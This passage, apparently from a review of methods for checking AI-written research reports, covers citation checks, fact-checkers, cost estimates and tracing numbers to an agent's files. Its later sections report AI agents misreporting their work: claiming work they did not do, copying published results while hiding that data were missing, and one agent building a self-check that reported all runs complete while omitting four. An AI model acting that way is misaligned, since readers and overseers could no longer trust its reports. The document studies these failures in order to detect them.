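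The judge's scores are rough. Two people independently scored 73 conclusions, giving the same score on 58% and scores within one point of each other on 96%. The judge agreed with one of them about as closely as they agreed with each other, but this person agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. If that held for Claude Sonnet 5, this person would consider about 37% of its conclusions misleading, plus any that the judge missed. That is still a large share, and the gap between Gemini and the GPT models is too wide for noise in the scores to explain.

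Part of the cause is that the agents rarely open the documents they cite. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search-result excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which often leave out a paper's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone reduced it nearly as much. Anyone who commissions a report can therefore prevent a good deal of overstatement by requiring the agent to open what it cites.

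Catching the rest afterwards takes far more reading than an ordinary support check, which compares each cited sentence only with its own source. If the heat pump report has 20 main conclusions and 100 sources, SmoothScore has to check 2,000 pairs of conclusions and sources twice, once for support and once for objections.

### Sources that the checker can't open

A checker that can't obtain a source should record that it didn't check the sentence, but some tools don't. Users of RefVerifier found that it sometimes retrieved only the free first pages of a paywalled paper and then returned "not supported". Onweller and colleagues give dead links, paywalls and blocked pages the same failing score, so a valid citation to a subscription journal scores the same as a made-up URL. Haque and colleagues separate inaccessible pages from pages that lack the claim, which is more useful because the two problems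 need different fixes.

Mocan and colleagues examined the 421 references for which RefVerifier found no full text. Of these, 231 had no free copy anywhere, 113 had a free copy that the tool missed, and 77 had no identifier to search with. If the 100 references in the heat pump report followed the same pattern, the tool would fail to obtain about 42. Someone with a library subscription could supply most of the 23 or so behind paywalls, and RefLens lets users add such papers by hand. The tool found 90% of works from 2020 to 2022 but only 45% of those from before 2015. The missing sources would therefore tend to be older, so a good score on the available sources may not hold for the rest.

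Dead web pages are easier to check, since the Wayback Machine may have a copy. A page that changes has to be checked against a copy from the day the agent read it. If there is no copy, a checker can look for other evidence. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that tries the cited link first, then runs a limited search and records whatever remains unresolved. But finding the claim on another page doesn't show that the cited page contained it.

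Another fallback is to compare the report with the notes the agent took while reading. Annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) did this without opening any external links. The comparison can find errors the agent made when turning its notes into a report, but if the notes misstate the source, a sentence that repeats them will pass.

### What a supported sentence can still get wrong

A sentence that faithfully reports a wrong source will pass a support check. Mocan and colleagues cite Greenberg's 2009 study of a claim about muscle damage that spread through a network of 242 papers. The claim gained authority from repeated citation although no data supported it. A paper that cited another paper in the network for this claim could have passed the check.

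Source quality varies between agents. Haque and colleagues sorted the cited websites into high-trust, such as the US securities regulator and Reuters, and low-trust, such as the social network X. About 40% of Gemini's sorted citations were low-trust, compared with 12% to 17% of OpenAI's. One report cited a post on X for the growth of Amazon's advertising revenue. The post may well be accurate, but an investor would want to see the figure in Amazon's accounts.

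A source may also be out of date, as Marsh's paper would be after the three larger trials, or the writer may have chosen it because it agrees with the conclusion. Even SmoothScore would miss the later trials if the report didn't cite them, since it reads only the cited documents.

A support check covers only sentences that cite a source. If 200 of the 300 factual sentences in the heat pump report have a citation, and 170 of those are fully supported, the support rate is 85% of cited sentences but only 57% of all factual sentences. *Verifiable by Construction* reports both kinds of figure. A buyer comparing tools should ask for both, because an agent can raise the rate for cited sentences by citing only its safest claims.

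Some claims may be true even though no source states them, such as "No trial has tested heat pumps in listed buildings." *GANDR* (2026), which tests a checker for legal answers, lists such claims of absence as an unsolved case. Professional analysts also leave many ordinary facts uncited. Haque and colleagues had to check claims in the human-written reports in their study by searching the web, because the reports often lacked citations.

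## Whether a claim is true

A truth check looks beyond the cited source, so it can cover the 100 factual sentences in the heat pump report that have no citation, and it can catch sentences that accurately repeat a source's mistake. It is harder than the checks described so far because the checker has to decide where to look, which sources to believe and when to stop searching.

### Six steps

Suppose the report contains this passage: "The city updated its housing register in 2021. It lists 8,000 rented flats, most of them with electric heaters. Replacing these heaters should be the council's first priority." Most automatic checkers would check it in six steps.

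1. Split the text into claims. A language model turns the passage into short statements such as "It lists 8,000 rented flats."
2. Restore the context. A search engine can't tell what "it" is, so the model rewrites the claim as "The city's 2021 housing register lists 8,000 rented flats."
3. Select the claims that evidence could settle. The sentence about priorities is an opinion, so the checker drops it.
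4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim, usually on the web.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
6. Combine the verdicts. Some checkers report the share of claims that passed, while others fail a whole sentence if any part of it fails.

The fifth step needs a separate verdict for unsettled claims, since finding no evidence for a claim is different from finding evidence against it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sorts the claims in AI-written company memos into four groups. An operating income of $4.5 billion is verified because it exactly matches the company's annual filing. A count of 400.4 million customer transactions is partially verified because the filing has a different figure, but not one different enough to clearly make the claim wrong. An average ticket of $89.11 is unverified because none of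 the collected documents gave a matching figure. The claim that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth is refuted because the filing does disclose it.

Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which reports the share of a text's claims that a reliable source supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches Google and makes up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for one claim. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) leaves out subjective and otherwise uncheckable content. Automatic checking seemed close to matching people at the time, and *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still cites the SAFE paper for that view.

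Later tests were less favourable. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran all three on a human-annotated benchmark. FActScore marked 47% of the unsupported claims as supported, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%.

### What splitting does to a sentence

Splitting a sentence can change what it claims. For example, a careless splitter might break "In flats with electric heaters, tenants saved $300 a year because the city installed heat pumps" into three pieces.

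| Piece | What the split changed |
|---|---|
| Tenants saved $300 a year. | The claim now covers every flat. |
| The city installed heat pumps. | The link to the saving is gone. |
| Some flats had electric heaters. | The condition no longer limits anything. |

If flats with gas boilers saved nothing, the first piece is false although the original sentence is true, and the checker raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that the splitter keeps the condition, but a mild winter caused the savings. The original sentence is then false, but the checker misses the error because every piece is true and none includes the causal claim.

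*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a checker missed an error. A report claimed that a study tested its agent on three named "multi-hop" question sets, meaning sets whose questions require combining several facts. The checker confirmed that the study used all three sets and passed the sentence, but it overlooked the word "multi-hop". One of the sets consists mostly of questions that need only one fact.

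Splitters also extract different numbers of claims from the same text. Zheng and colleagues compared the claims each tool extracted with the annotators' list, scoring the match from 0 to 100. VeriScore scored 78 on one benchmark and 47 on the other, and FActScore scored 59 and 31. Based on the cases they inspected, the researchers suspect that the tools break unfamiliar text into too many small or repeated claims. The share of supported claims then depends partly on how finely the tool splits the text.

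Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving each sentence a single verdict. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or unsettled, the whole sentence gets that label. Their costs per claim are therefore costs per sentence.

### An agent that reads whole documents

SAFE and VeriScore check claims mainly against snippets, the short extracts that a search engine returns. A snippet can be enough to check when Marsh published a paper, but it is rarely enough to check whether heat pumps save less in badly insulated flats, because the evidence for that is spread over a paper's methods, tables and caveats.

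DeepFact-Eval, the agent that Huang and colleagues built, first reads the whole report to work out what the sentence it is checking means. It then writes up to five search queries to cover the relevant literature, fetches the documents and has a cheaper model summarise them. Next it queries each document about details that the summary may have left out. If there is still not enough evidence, it searches once more. Finally it gives a verdict with its reasons. On average it reads about 517,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to check one sentence.

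To test it, they built a benchmark of 944 claims from 20 deep research reports in six fields. The scores come from the 621 claims in 15 of these reports, and the other 323 were the validation set. They counted both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported. All the checkers in this table ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They reported the accuracies, false alarm rates and costs, and the detection rates are calculated from their figures.

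| Checker | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | about 77% | 63% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | about 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | about 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five sentences at a time | 77.9% | about 62% | 12% | $0.30 |
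| DeepFact-Eval, one sentence at a time | 83.4% | about 76% | 12% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the test sentences are supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would score about 60%, higher than both SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE catches as many errors as DeepFact-Eval, but it also flags most of the supported sentences because it tends to answer "unsupported" when its search finds nothing. By contrast, GPT-Researcher accepts almost any sentence if it finds a document on the right topic.

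SAFE performed very differently here than in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, where it let most unsupported claims through. This is partly because Zheng and colleagues scored each claim separately, whereas Huang and colleagues failed a sentence if any part of it failed, which produces more correct flags and more false ones. The sentences Huang and colleagues tested are also more technical, so fewer of them can be confirmed or refuted from snippets.

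Huang and colleagues found that checking sentences in groups lowered overall accuracy by seven points, a loss they call minor. The false alarm rate hardly changed, but the share of errors caught fell from about three-quarters to little more than half.

The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists who labelled the claims revised their labels after reading its arguments but saw none from SAFE. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark revised in this way can drift towards the tendencies of the agents used to challenge it. Their tests on other benchmarks partly address this concern. On ExpertQA, a set of answers that experts had graded earlier, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the label on 90 of 200 sentences. Experts rechecked 30 of these without seeing the original label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. But the experts could use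 language models, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

A search can also lead to a source that is wrong. DeepFact-Eval passed the claim that earlier researchers had trained a model to score long texts, because a published paper described their work that way. Those researchers had only used existing models as judges. Ding and colleagues point out that no current benchmark tests every step, from the claim to its citation, the passage, and the reliability of the source.

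### Specialists and planted errors

Huang and colleagues first tried using only people to label the claims. They recruited doctoral students who had published in the relevant field. The students wrote the research questions and chose the reports they felt surest about. The researchers hid 143 claims whose answers they already knew among the rest, and told the students that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, the students were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims, though they had been confident in their answers.

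The specialists then reviewed the verdicts of three agents in turn, each stronger than the last, and changed their own answers where an agent had better evidence. They were not told how good the agents were. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

These percentages come from an unusual set of claims. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were errors that Huang and colleagues had planted by altering real sentences from the reports. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers. In another, they changed about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%, far above the specialists.

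The 60.8% therefore mostly measures how often the specialists detected errors. They gave 87 right answers, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 53% to 73%. They would probably be right more often on an ordinary report, where most sentences are sound. For example, people who catch 55% of errors and pass 95% of sound sentences would score about 61% on the hidden claims, but 84% on a set in which 27% of the sentences are wrong. Huang and colleagues found that 27% error rate in the test set after leaving out the planted errors. Even that rate is probably too high for an average sentence, because they deliberately sampled important sentences and ones that an earlier checker had doubted.

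The planted errors affect the agents' scores too. They make up about half of the unsupported sentences in the test set, and the main results don't separate them from the errors that the report-writing systems made themselves. DeepFact-Eval's detection rate on the systems' own errors could therefore be higher or lower than 76%.

The improvement from reviewing the agents is better evidence, since the specialists faced the same hidden claims each time. Looking again seems to have helped very little. In the first review round, the specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong. They adopted the agent's answer on 32 of the 40 claims where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own correct verdict on 19 of the 23 claims where the agent was wrong.

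All three review rounds together took about half as much time as the first round without help. Part of the saving must come from the specialists already knowing the reports. Still, an expert who has to check a report should probably have an agent check it first and then review the agent's evidence. Nobody in this study started with the agent's verdict, so the study doesn't show whether an expert who did would resist the agent's mistakes equally well.

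### Statements without a citation

DeepResearchEval checks uncited statements as well as cited ones. It splits a report into parts and extracts the statements in each that involve something checkable, such as a number, date, event or person. An agent running on GPT-5 mini then searches the web to check each statement, with up to 30 turns to reach a verdict. The agent is also given the surrounding text and the original research task. It labels the statement "right" if the evidence agrees, "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it and "unknown" if there is too little evidence.

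Wang and colleagues used it on 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial systems in their 2025 versions. The table gives average counts per report for four of those systems.

| System | Checkable statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 48 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 67 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 61 | 36 | 9 | 16 |

For all nine systems, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones. A percentage score also doesn't show how many doubtful statements a reader has to check. Gemini and DeepSeek both had about 76% of their statements confirmed, but the average Gemini report has 20 doubtful statements, compared with 6 in the average DeepSeek report.

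In a small test of the agent, four experts labelled 80 statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73%, with "wrong" and "unknown" counted as the same verdict. One expert then reviewed 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and sided with the agent on 70% of them. Huang and colleagues also found that most disputes went against the people on a second look. But GPT-5.2 comes from the same company as the agent, so the 70% may be too high.

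### Newer checkers

EAVer is one of two checkers from the second half of 2026 that try to improve on SAFE and VeriScore. Older tools often search again for evidence they have already found. EAVer groups claims about the same person, thing or event, searches only when it is unsure of a group, and keeps short notes on the evidence for later claims to reuse. Zheng and colleagues counted about 3 searches per text for EAVer, 107 for SAFE and 16 for VeriFastScore, the most efficient older tool they tested. EAVer still passed 36% of unsupported claims on the human-annotated benchmark, the same share as VeriFastScore.

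EAVer's weak point is deciding when to search. It was right on 85% of claims when its confidence was high and 80% when its confidence was lowest, but only 67% in between. Zheng and colleagues think that claims only partly familiar to the model lead to vague searches. For example, a search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread.

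The other new checker is *ElementCheck* (2026). On 2,468 sentences that all the tools had processed, its accuracy, averaged over the possible verdicts, was about 5 percentage points higher than VeriScore's and 9 points higher than that of another tool, FastFact. Its developers ran SAFE with only one model because SAFE needs so much computation, so "negligible" in the cost table is a relative term.

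Neither team reports results on the DeepFact benchmark, so their scores don't show whether either tool would beat DeepFact-Eval on deep research reports. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 83.4% to 87.2% and lowered its false alarm rate to 8%. Newer models may do better still, but these tests don't include them.

### The price of checking the heat pump report

At OpenAI's December 2025 prices, checking all 300 factual sentences one at a time would cost $348 ($1.16 each), and checking them in batches of ten would cost $63. *Understanding before verifying* estimates that checking whether a source supports a claim costs about one cent per citation, or a little over $2 for the report's 200 cited sentences.

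Suppose again that 30 of the 300 sentences are wrong. At the rates in the table, the $348 check would catch about 23 of them and raise 32 false alarms. The $63 check would catch about 17 and raise 30 false alarms, so it saves $285 but misses about six more errors. If the reader needs half an hour to resolve each flag, either check leaves her with more than 20 hours of work, which will usually cost far more than the check itself.

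A reader can also spend her budget on checking fewer sentences. Huang and colleagues rate claims by importance from 1 to 5, where 5 means the report's main argument fails without the claim. Wu and colleagues verify only claims that could change their judgment of a report. DeepFact-Eval could check the 60 most important sentences one at a time for about $70, or all 300 in groups of ten for $63. Checking only the 60 is better if the reader can tell which sentences her decision depends on, but it will miss any errors in the other 240, including ones that turn out to matter.

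### Claims that no search can settle

Some claims can't be settled by more searching. The simplest example is a forecast such as "Heat pump prices will fall by 20% by 2030," which is neither true nor false yet. Huang and colleagues class statements about the future as unverifiable, together with opinions, research questions and speculation such as "This technique could revolutionize personalized medicine." They also told their specialists not to write questions that required predictions. The accuracy figures for DeepFact-Eval are therefore of little use for judging the forecasts in a policy report, although the report's advice may depend on those forecasts.

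If a report attributes a forecast of a 2030 price to an energy agency, a checker can still confirm that the agency published it, when, and under what assumptions. It should then label the attribution as confirmed and the forecast as open. If a tool puts one green tick on the whole sentence, a reader may easily think the tool has confirmed the price too.

Contested claims need a different kind of answer. Under DeepFact's rules, a sentence counts as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. One report called reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling projects in changing conditions. A specialist found recent reviews that praised it, but also found that other methods were still widely regarded as the best, and marked the sentence inconclusive. This verdict is right, but it doesn't tell the reader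 which side the evidence favors.

A single paper can contain evidence for and against a conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues examined a report's conclusion that one way of generating images looked more promising than another. In one paper behind this conclusion, the model beat a rival in human ratings but scored lower on an automatic test. Rewriting such a conclusion often works better than grading it. For example, if five trials disagree, "Heat pumps save tenants money" is contested, but a checker can settle the claim that "three of five trials found savings."

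Evidence can also change after a report cites it. A benchmark of scientific claims labels as true the claim that attention-deficit drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. DeepFact-Eval disputes this, citing newer studies with longer follow-up that found a modestly higher risk of cardiovascular disease. But those studies cover a broader set of conditions than the claim's serious events, so the claim could still be true as worded. A useful verdict here would give the date of the evidence and the outcome each study measured.

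New findings are the hardest claims to check by search, because the better a report's original research is, the less anyone else will have published about it. Huang and colleagues compare their checkers to literature reviewers, who can't run an experiment when they find nothing published on a question. When the checker finds nothing, it returns "inconclusive", and once inconclusive and contradicted claims are merged into "unsupported", a real discovery gets the same label as a made-up one. Suppose the heat pump report includes an original survey of 400 tenants, which found that 62% would accept a heat pump. No search will confirm that number, so a checker would need to get the survey responses and count them.

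## Whether the numbers can be recomputed and traced

Suppose the heat pump report says that "248 of the 400 tenants, or 62%, would accept a heat pump." A checker can divide 248 by 400 to see whether the figures agree with one another, count the answers in the survey file to see whether the figures match the data, or look in the agent's files for the calculation that produced them. The last check might show that 248 and 62% are results from homeowners the agent also surveyed.

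The agreement test needs only the document, recomputing needs the data, and tracing needs the files that the author's calculations produced. Recounting the tenants' answers would also expose the mix-up with the homeowners, but tracing avoids repeating the analysis, which can take hours or days.

### Numbers that can't all be right

Researchers used software to check whether reported numbers agree long before language models could write papers. Psychology papers often report a test statistic together with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The statistic and the sample size determine the p-value, so a program can recompute it. If a paper reports t = 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and p = 0.01, the tool statcheck will calculate that p should be 0.036. According to *Beyond fabrication*, Nuijten and colleagues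 ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values in 2016 and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, finds averages that can't occur with the reported sample size. Suppose 25 tenants rate their comfort in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the report gives a mean of 5.13. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 128 gives a mean of 5.12 and a total of 129 gives 5.16, so no set of 25 ratings gives 5.13. Either the mean or the sample size is wrong, unless some tenants skipped the question and the report didn't mention it.

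With 25 people, a mean can have only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings (.00, .04, .08 and so on), so GRIM would catch about three in four means typed at random. With 100 people or more, every ending can occur and the test catches nothing. GRIM therefore can't check a two-decimal mean from the survey of 400 tenants, but the same reasoning works for a percentage with one decimal. A figure of 62.4% would be impossible, because 249 tenants are 62.25% and 250 are 62.5%.

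Both tests can show that a number is wrong, but not that it is right. A language model that invents a survey can easily invent a mean that fits the sample size. Few of the 150 numbers in the heat pump report would suit either test, since policy reports rarely print test statistics or the means of small samples. Checking ordinary arithmetic would catch more errors, such as the wrong total for 8,000 flats at $300 each, but the checker first has to work out which numbers belong together. Skepthical, an AI reviewer of scientific papers, also has a module for checking numbers.

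### Recomputing from the data

A checker with the data can rerun the author's code, write new code from the author's description of the method, or change the analysis in reasonable ways to see whether the result holds. Recent studies have tried all three with AI agents that write and run programs.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers and set them 221 tasks. They had run the code three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 93% of the tasks right and had every task right for 78% of the papers. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62% of the tasks right and had every task right for 36% of the papers. It often failed to repair code that needed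 missing packages or pointed to folders on somebody else's computer. These rates don't measure the reliability of social science, because the selection removed papers whose code didn't work.

The results on the ten impossible tasks are more useful for anyone who wants an independent check. Without the paper, Claude Code and Codex always recognised that they couldn't compute the answer. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper, Claude Code recognised this only 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the data were missing. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a test on 28 papers from an older benchmark suggests a similar problem. Both agents scored 100% when they could see the titles and authors, and 89% and 77% when they couldn't.

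A checker should therefore not see the result it is trying to reproduce. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers that other researchers had already confirmed to be reproducible. The agents received each paper's data, a description of its methods with the results removed, and blank copies of its tables, and had to write the code themselves.

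Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the estimates had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing "positive" would score 68%. Over 80% of the best agent's estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual 95% margin. These percentages exclude the estimates that agents failed to produce, about one in five on average. Even the best agent reproduced only about a quarter of whole tables almost exactly.

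The agents' results also varied between runs. Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 papers, and in 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs, the same agent's two estimates of the same number differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a number. The cause was often missing information in the paper. One paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties, so an agent guessed that 100 meant Democrats, when the right code was 200.

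Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, tested 20 published studies that use SEER, a large US registry of cancer cases. They split the findings into 2,190 separate claims, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to reproduce them from each paper and the registry's documentation. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, counting a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. Another 3.5% were within 10%. The reproduction rate for individual papers ranged from 53% to 99.5%.

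This agent could read the published results, so it may have tried analyses until one matched. The 5% margin is also wide for some purposes, since a published 62% would pass if the data gave 59% or 65%. Even so, 420 claims failed. To find out why, Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the failures, then checked its diagnoses against the saved evidence.

| Cause of the failure | Claims | Share |
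|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable, or probably revised since publication | 251 | 60% |
| Paper doesn't describe the analysis fully | 47 | 11% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 7% |
| The agent's own mistake | 48 | 11% |
| Suspected mistake in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 5% |
| Cause unclear | 26 | 6% |

None of these categories consists of mistakes by the original researchers, although the 26 unclear cases may include some. A failed reproduction shows only that the number, the available data and the checker's version of the method are inconsistent, and somebody still has to find out which is at fault. A successful one shows that the number follows from the data by that method, but the survey may still have asked a leading question.

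An AI-written report should be easier to reproduce than an old cancer study, because the agent can hand over its data, code and software along with the text. Missing data, vague descriptions and missing software caused 326 of the 420 failures. If a report avoided all three and the other causes were as common as in this study, about 5% of its numbers would still fail. That would be 7 or 8 of the 150 numbers in the heat pump report, which a person could look into in an afternoon.

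Liu and colleagues also tested whether findings hold up under a different but defensible analysis. Of 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced, AI analysts flagged 55 as depending heavily on some choice the researchers had made. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of these cases and found that nine did not threaten the conclusion and one needed more work. In one of the nine, the AI had changed the definition of bone cancer, which added 3,974 records and altered which disease the study was about. One reviewer's assessment of ten cases can't give a reliable rate, but it suggests most such flags are false alarms.

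Trying many alternatives also takes a lot of computing. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system for finance papers that used about 88 agents on the median paper. The median time for ten sampled runs was 22.4 hours, including time that agents spent waiting for one another.

Many numbers in financial reports don't need a new analysis because they come straight from a database. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes 1,800 questions of this kind, using data on Chinese shares from 2023 to 2025. A model has to check statements against the database, calculate indicators or apply a rule to the figures. Zhu and colleagues score the answer separately from the model's choice of fields and rows, because a model can reach a right answer from the wrong data.

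### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can also run an experiment correctly and then describe it wrongly. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written research papers. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a good follow-up would need. Nine agents each worked on all 15 proposals with no time limit and submitted a paper, code and logs for each one, for a total of 135 submissions.

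GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times. The criteria included an integrity gate, which required a submission to meet every condition for honest and verifiable work. Only 21 passed: 11 by GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. No submission met all of the scientists' requirements. Of the 114 that failed the gate, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work that the agent hadn't done. Only two presented typed-in results as computed ones.

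The agents could review their own work up to five times. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned runs out of its schedule and then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check missed them and reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

*Beyond fabrication* examines whether numbers that contradict the evidence are invented, using the files that Lee and colleagues released. Two researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by comparing each with the results in the agent's files. One researcher did most of the labelling, and the two agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors and 211 were real claims. Of the real claims, 158 were traceable, meaning that the files held the same value for the quantity the paper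 described.

The other 53 numbers had no such support, but 47 of them appeared in the agent's files as a result for a different experiment, metric or run, or as an unrelated value. After adjusting for the sample not being random, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers appear in the files in one of these ways.

One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Another gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the matching log entry was a time of 1.57 seconds. Some agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of three. Only six numbers were missing from the files altogether, and these weren't necessarily invented. Some came from earlier literature, and others looked like the results of calculations the agent made while writing and never saved.

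This share comes from one benchmark of computational science and could differ in other fields. It still matters for the design of checkers, because the obvious test, searching the agent's files for the number, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. Large result files contain so many values that most numbers will match one of them.

### How the tracing checker works

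The checker in *Beyond fabrication* uses fixed rules and no language model. It extracts numbers that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It ignores plain whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, so it would skip the 8,000 flats in the heat pump report. For each number, it keeps the surrounding words or, if the number is in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.

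It then searches the result files that the agent's programs wrote, but not the agent's notes, code or draft paper, since a number in the agent's own prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. Each value in these files comes with some label, such as a column heading or a file name. When a value matches the number after rounding, the checker compares the words around the two:

score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words around the number in the paper))

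Suppose the report states that heating bills in rented flats fell by 18.4%. Leaving out minor words, the claim has five words: heating, bills, rented, flats, fell. The only 0.184 in the files is labelled "heating bills detached houses". The claim and the label share two of their seven distinct words, so the score is 2 / (√7 × √5), or 0.34. A label of "heating bills rented flats" would score 0.80. The wrong entry still passes this step because the threshold is only 0.12.

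In the second step, the checker makes decoys by raising and lowering the last digit of the reported value by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Here that gives ten values from 17.4% to 19.4%. It scores each decoy as if it were in the report, and certifies the original only if it scores higher than every decoy. If the files give 18.0% for rented flats, the decoy 18.0% scores 0.80 and the false claim fails. If the real figure is 12.1%, no decoy is close to it, and the checker certifies the false claim. The checker can therefore miss a mix-up between two results with similar labels.

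Real labels are often further apart than these. In one paper, the number 0.8749 matched an entry labelled as the quantity in the sentence, with a score of 0.38, higher than any decoy's. In another, 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number. Annotators who couldn't see the checker's verdicts judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

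The checker certified 85 of the 211 real claims, and 78 of these were traceable. On submissions that the researchers had set aside until its rules were final, it got 27 out of 29. They also tested it on numbers that are certainly wrong, using decoys that it doesn't use in its own calculation. It certified 1.3% of them, compared with 18.9% when it used the word score alone. On the real claims, the decoy step's only effect was to reduce the number of correct certifications. The step protects against invented numbers that happen to match something, which were rare in this sample.

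The drawback is that the checker certifies only about 23% of all claims. Most of the uncertified claims were traceable (57% in the set-aside submissions and 72% in the others), so treating every uncertified number as an error would usually be wrong. If the 150 numbers in the heat pump report were like these claims, the checker would certify about 35 and leave 115 for a person to check, and 66 to 83 of those would be traceable.

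### A language model and a second judge

The researchers gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, along with the passage from the paper, the labelling guide and the checker's three best matches. The table compares the methods on 129 claims not used to tune them.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Untraceable numbers accepted (of 35) | Numbers left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears somewhere in the files | 94 | 33 | 2 |
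| Rule-based checker | 51 | 6 | 72 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 | 27 |
| Checker and language model agree | 51 | 1 | 77 |

The language model leaves a person far less to check but lets through nearly a third of the untraceable numbers. Accepting a number only if both methods pass it lets through just one, but a person then has to check about 60% of the claims. The better choice depends on how serious an error would be. For the number behind a $72 million programme, a reader should want both methods, while for background figures the language model is probably enough. The comparison slightly favours the language model, because the model relied on the checker to find the three candidates.

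The researchers also ran the checker on 99 complete submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, since the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents in the labelled sample. Traceability can't fully explain the gap, because a checker that certified only half of Astra's traceable numbers could not reach 76% overall. The checker must work much better on Astra's papers, perhaps because Astra labels its results more clearly. The Astra figure is also based on only four submissions, with 113 numbers in total.

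Claude Opus 5.5 is the odd case. The judge rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applies only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so it checks mainly headline results, which Opus 5.5 may report more carefully than the rest. The researchers read 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand and found that some were traceable and others were in no file, which isn't enough to tell whether uneven care explains the gap.

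The count of 21 passes out of 135 also depends on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the 30. The two judges agreed on 22. Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again, so the gap isn't random noise. Nobody asked human experts to settle the disagreements, so it's unclear which judge is more accurate.

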